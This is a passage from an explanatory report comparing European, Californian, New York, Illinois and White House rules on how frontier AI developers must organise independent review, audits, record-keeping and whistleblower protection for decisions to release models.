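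| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer must describe its own governance | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developer must publish a safety framework | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted in 2026, with audits from 2028 | Auditor must assess internal controls | Required every year, with rules on conflicts |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Internal controls and a board committee | Included, but not enforceable |

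So far these rules have led developers to publish more, but not always to make clearer who decides. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. The institute judged that the frameworks still sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority".

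#### The European code

Developers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They can choose another way, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but they must comply with the Act itself. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can enforce these parts of the Act by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

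The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers that sign up to write a framework describing how they divide responsibility for severe risks and what criteria they use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. This helps stop a company from setting its standard after seeing the test results, though most of the results may already be in by that deadline.

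The code's rules on roles are more relevant to independence. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories assign oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body. They also assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to tell the board whether the company's risk processes are adequate. These people should all have suitable staff, money, computing power and access to information. A reviewer could cite this rule if the launch team says no machines are available.

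The code states the audit rule more firmly in some parts than in others. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, a guide from an association of security professionals, lists the levels at which a company must assign responsibility and includes internal and external auditors only "if available". Gomez and colleagues conclude that developers must arrange some form of assurance for the board but can decide how to organise and staff it. A developer without internal auditors could therefore probably give the job to another group.

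The code lists "structural independence" as an example of how to promote a healthy risk culture, along with incentives for objective assessment and protection against retaliation. A regulator could cite it when questioning a developer whose product managers reviewed their own safeguards, but would find it harder to prove a breach, because the developer could point to other examples it had followed.

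The code's rules on records may be more useful than its rules on roles. Signatories must document important risk decisions and the reasons for them, keep the documents for at least ten years, and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. These rules presumably cover an override. They less clearly cover the reviewers' early drafts, hours or later careers, so a company that wants to be able to prove its review was independent will need to keep those records voluntarily.

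Somebody also has to read the records. When the code was published in 2025, the experts who had led drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. With a small staff, the office would probably look at a developer's files mainly after an incident.

OpenAI's response to the code shows how a company can satisfy an oversight rule without changing who makes the decisions. OpenAI assigns oversight of severe risks for EU purposes to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that supplies its models in Europe. It does not say who those directors are or whether they can stop a launch that leadership in San Francisco has approved. A parent company usually appoints its subsidiary's directors, which would make them weak judges of its decisions.

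#### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the official summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53*. The requirement to implement the framework makes following it a legal duty. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's guide, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the use of outside assessors and, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, the internal governance that makes sure staff follow these processes.

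These requirements only cover what a developer must describe, so a company that let its product team review the safeguards could apparently comply by saying so. Disclosure still has some value, because a company may be embarrassed to publish such an arrangement, and outsiders can criticise it if it does. But the law also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little, because the state can hold it to what it writes.

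New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither New York nor California requires independent audits, and New York's law doesn't protect whistleblowers, according to the comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California does protect them, and Wilson Sonsini reports that an employee there who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. This gives a reviewer at a Californian company some legal help if they lose their job for raising an objection.

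Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern auditors more directly. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required auditors of AI systems to register with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill had led to mandatory audits of frontier developers by July 2026, when Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) described Illinois as the first state to require them. A company should check the status of both bills before relying on them.

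#### Illinois

Illinois' SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor checks compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks. Skadden explains that the auditor also assesses the company's internal controls.

The law deals with the most obvious financial conflicts. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the fee cannot depend on the result. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the audit report must cover conflicts of interest among the people who carried out the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it. Wilson Sonsini notes that the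 developer must also give the auditor unredacted versions of documents it has published with redactions.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat, so an auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. But Illinois requires the developer, within 30 days of receiving the audit report, to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). A lenient auditor therefore runs some risk of embarrassment if a serious failure follows.

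The other weakness is that the auditor measures a developer mainly against a framework the developer wrote. If that framework lets the chief executive launch without the reviewers' advice, doing so doesn't violate it. A determined auditor could go further when assessing internal controls, which could reasonably include checking whether reviewers had enough time and whether anybody acted on their findings. The auditor can also recommend improvements. Much will depend on how the first few auditors interpret their task, and nobody will see their reports before 2028.

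Illinois's rules on complaints may help reviewers sooner. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a large developer must let employees report concerns anonymously, give those employees monthly updates, and send its officers and directors a quarterly summary. If a summary shows that two reviewers complained about a shortened test, a director has a reason to ask for the records of that review.

#### The White House accord

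Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

Those are the right subjects, and the accord reaches several companies whose own frameworks hardly mention audit. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company would break no law by hiring a friendly auditor or giving its board committee nothing to read. Directors can still use the accord. Because their company has publicly accepted the idea of a board committee and an outside auditor,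 it is awkward for an executive to refuse when the committee asks to see the reviewers' first drafts.
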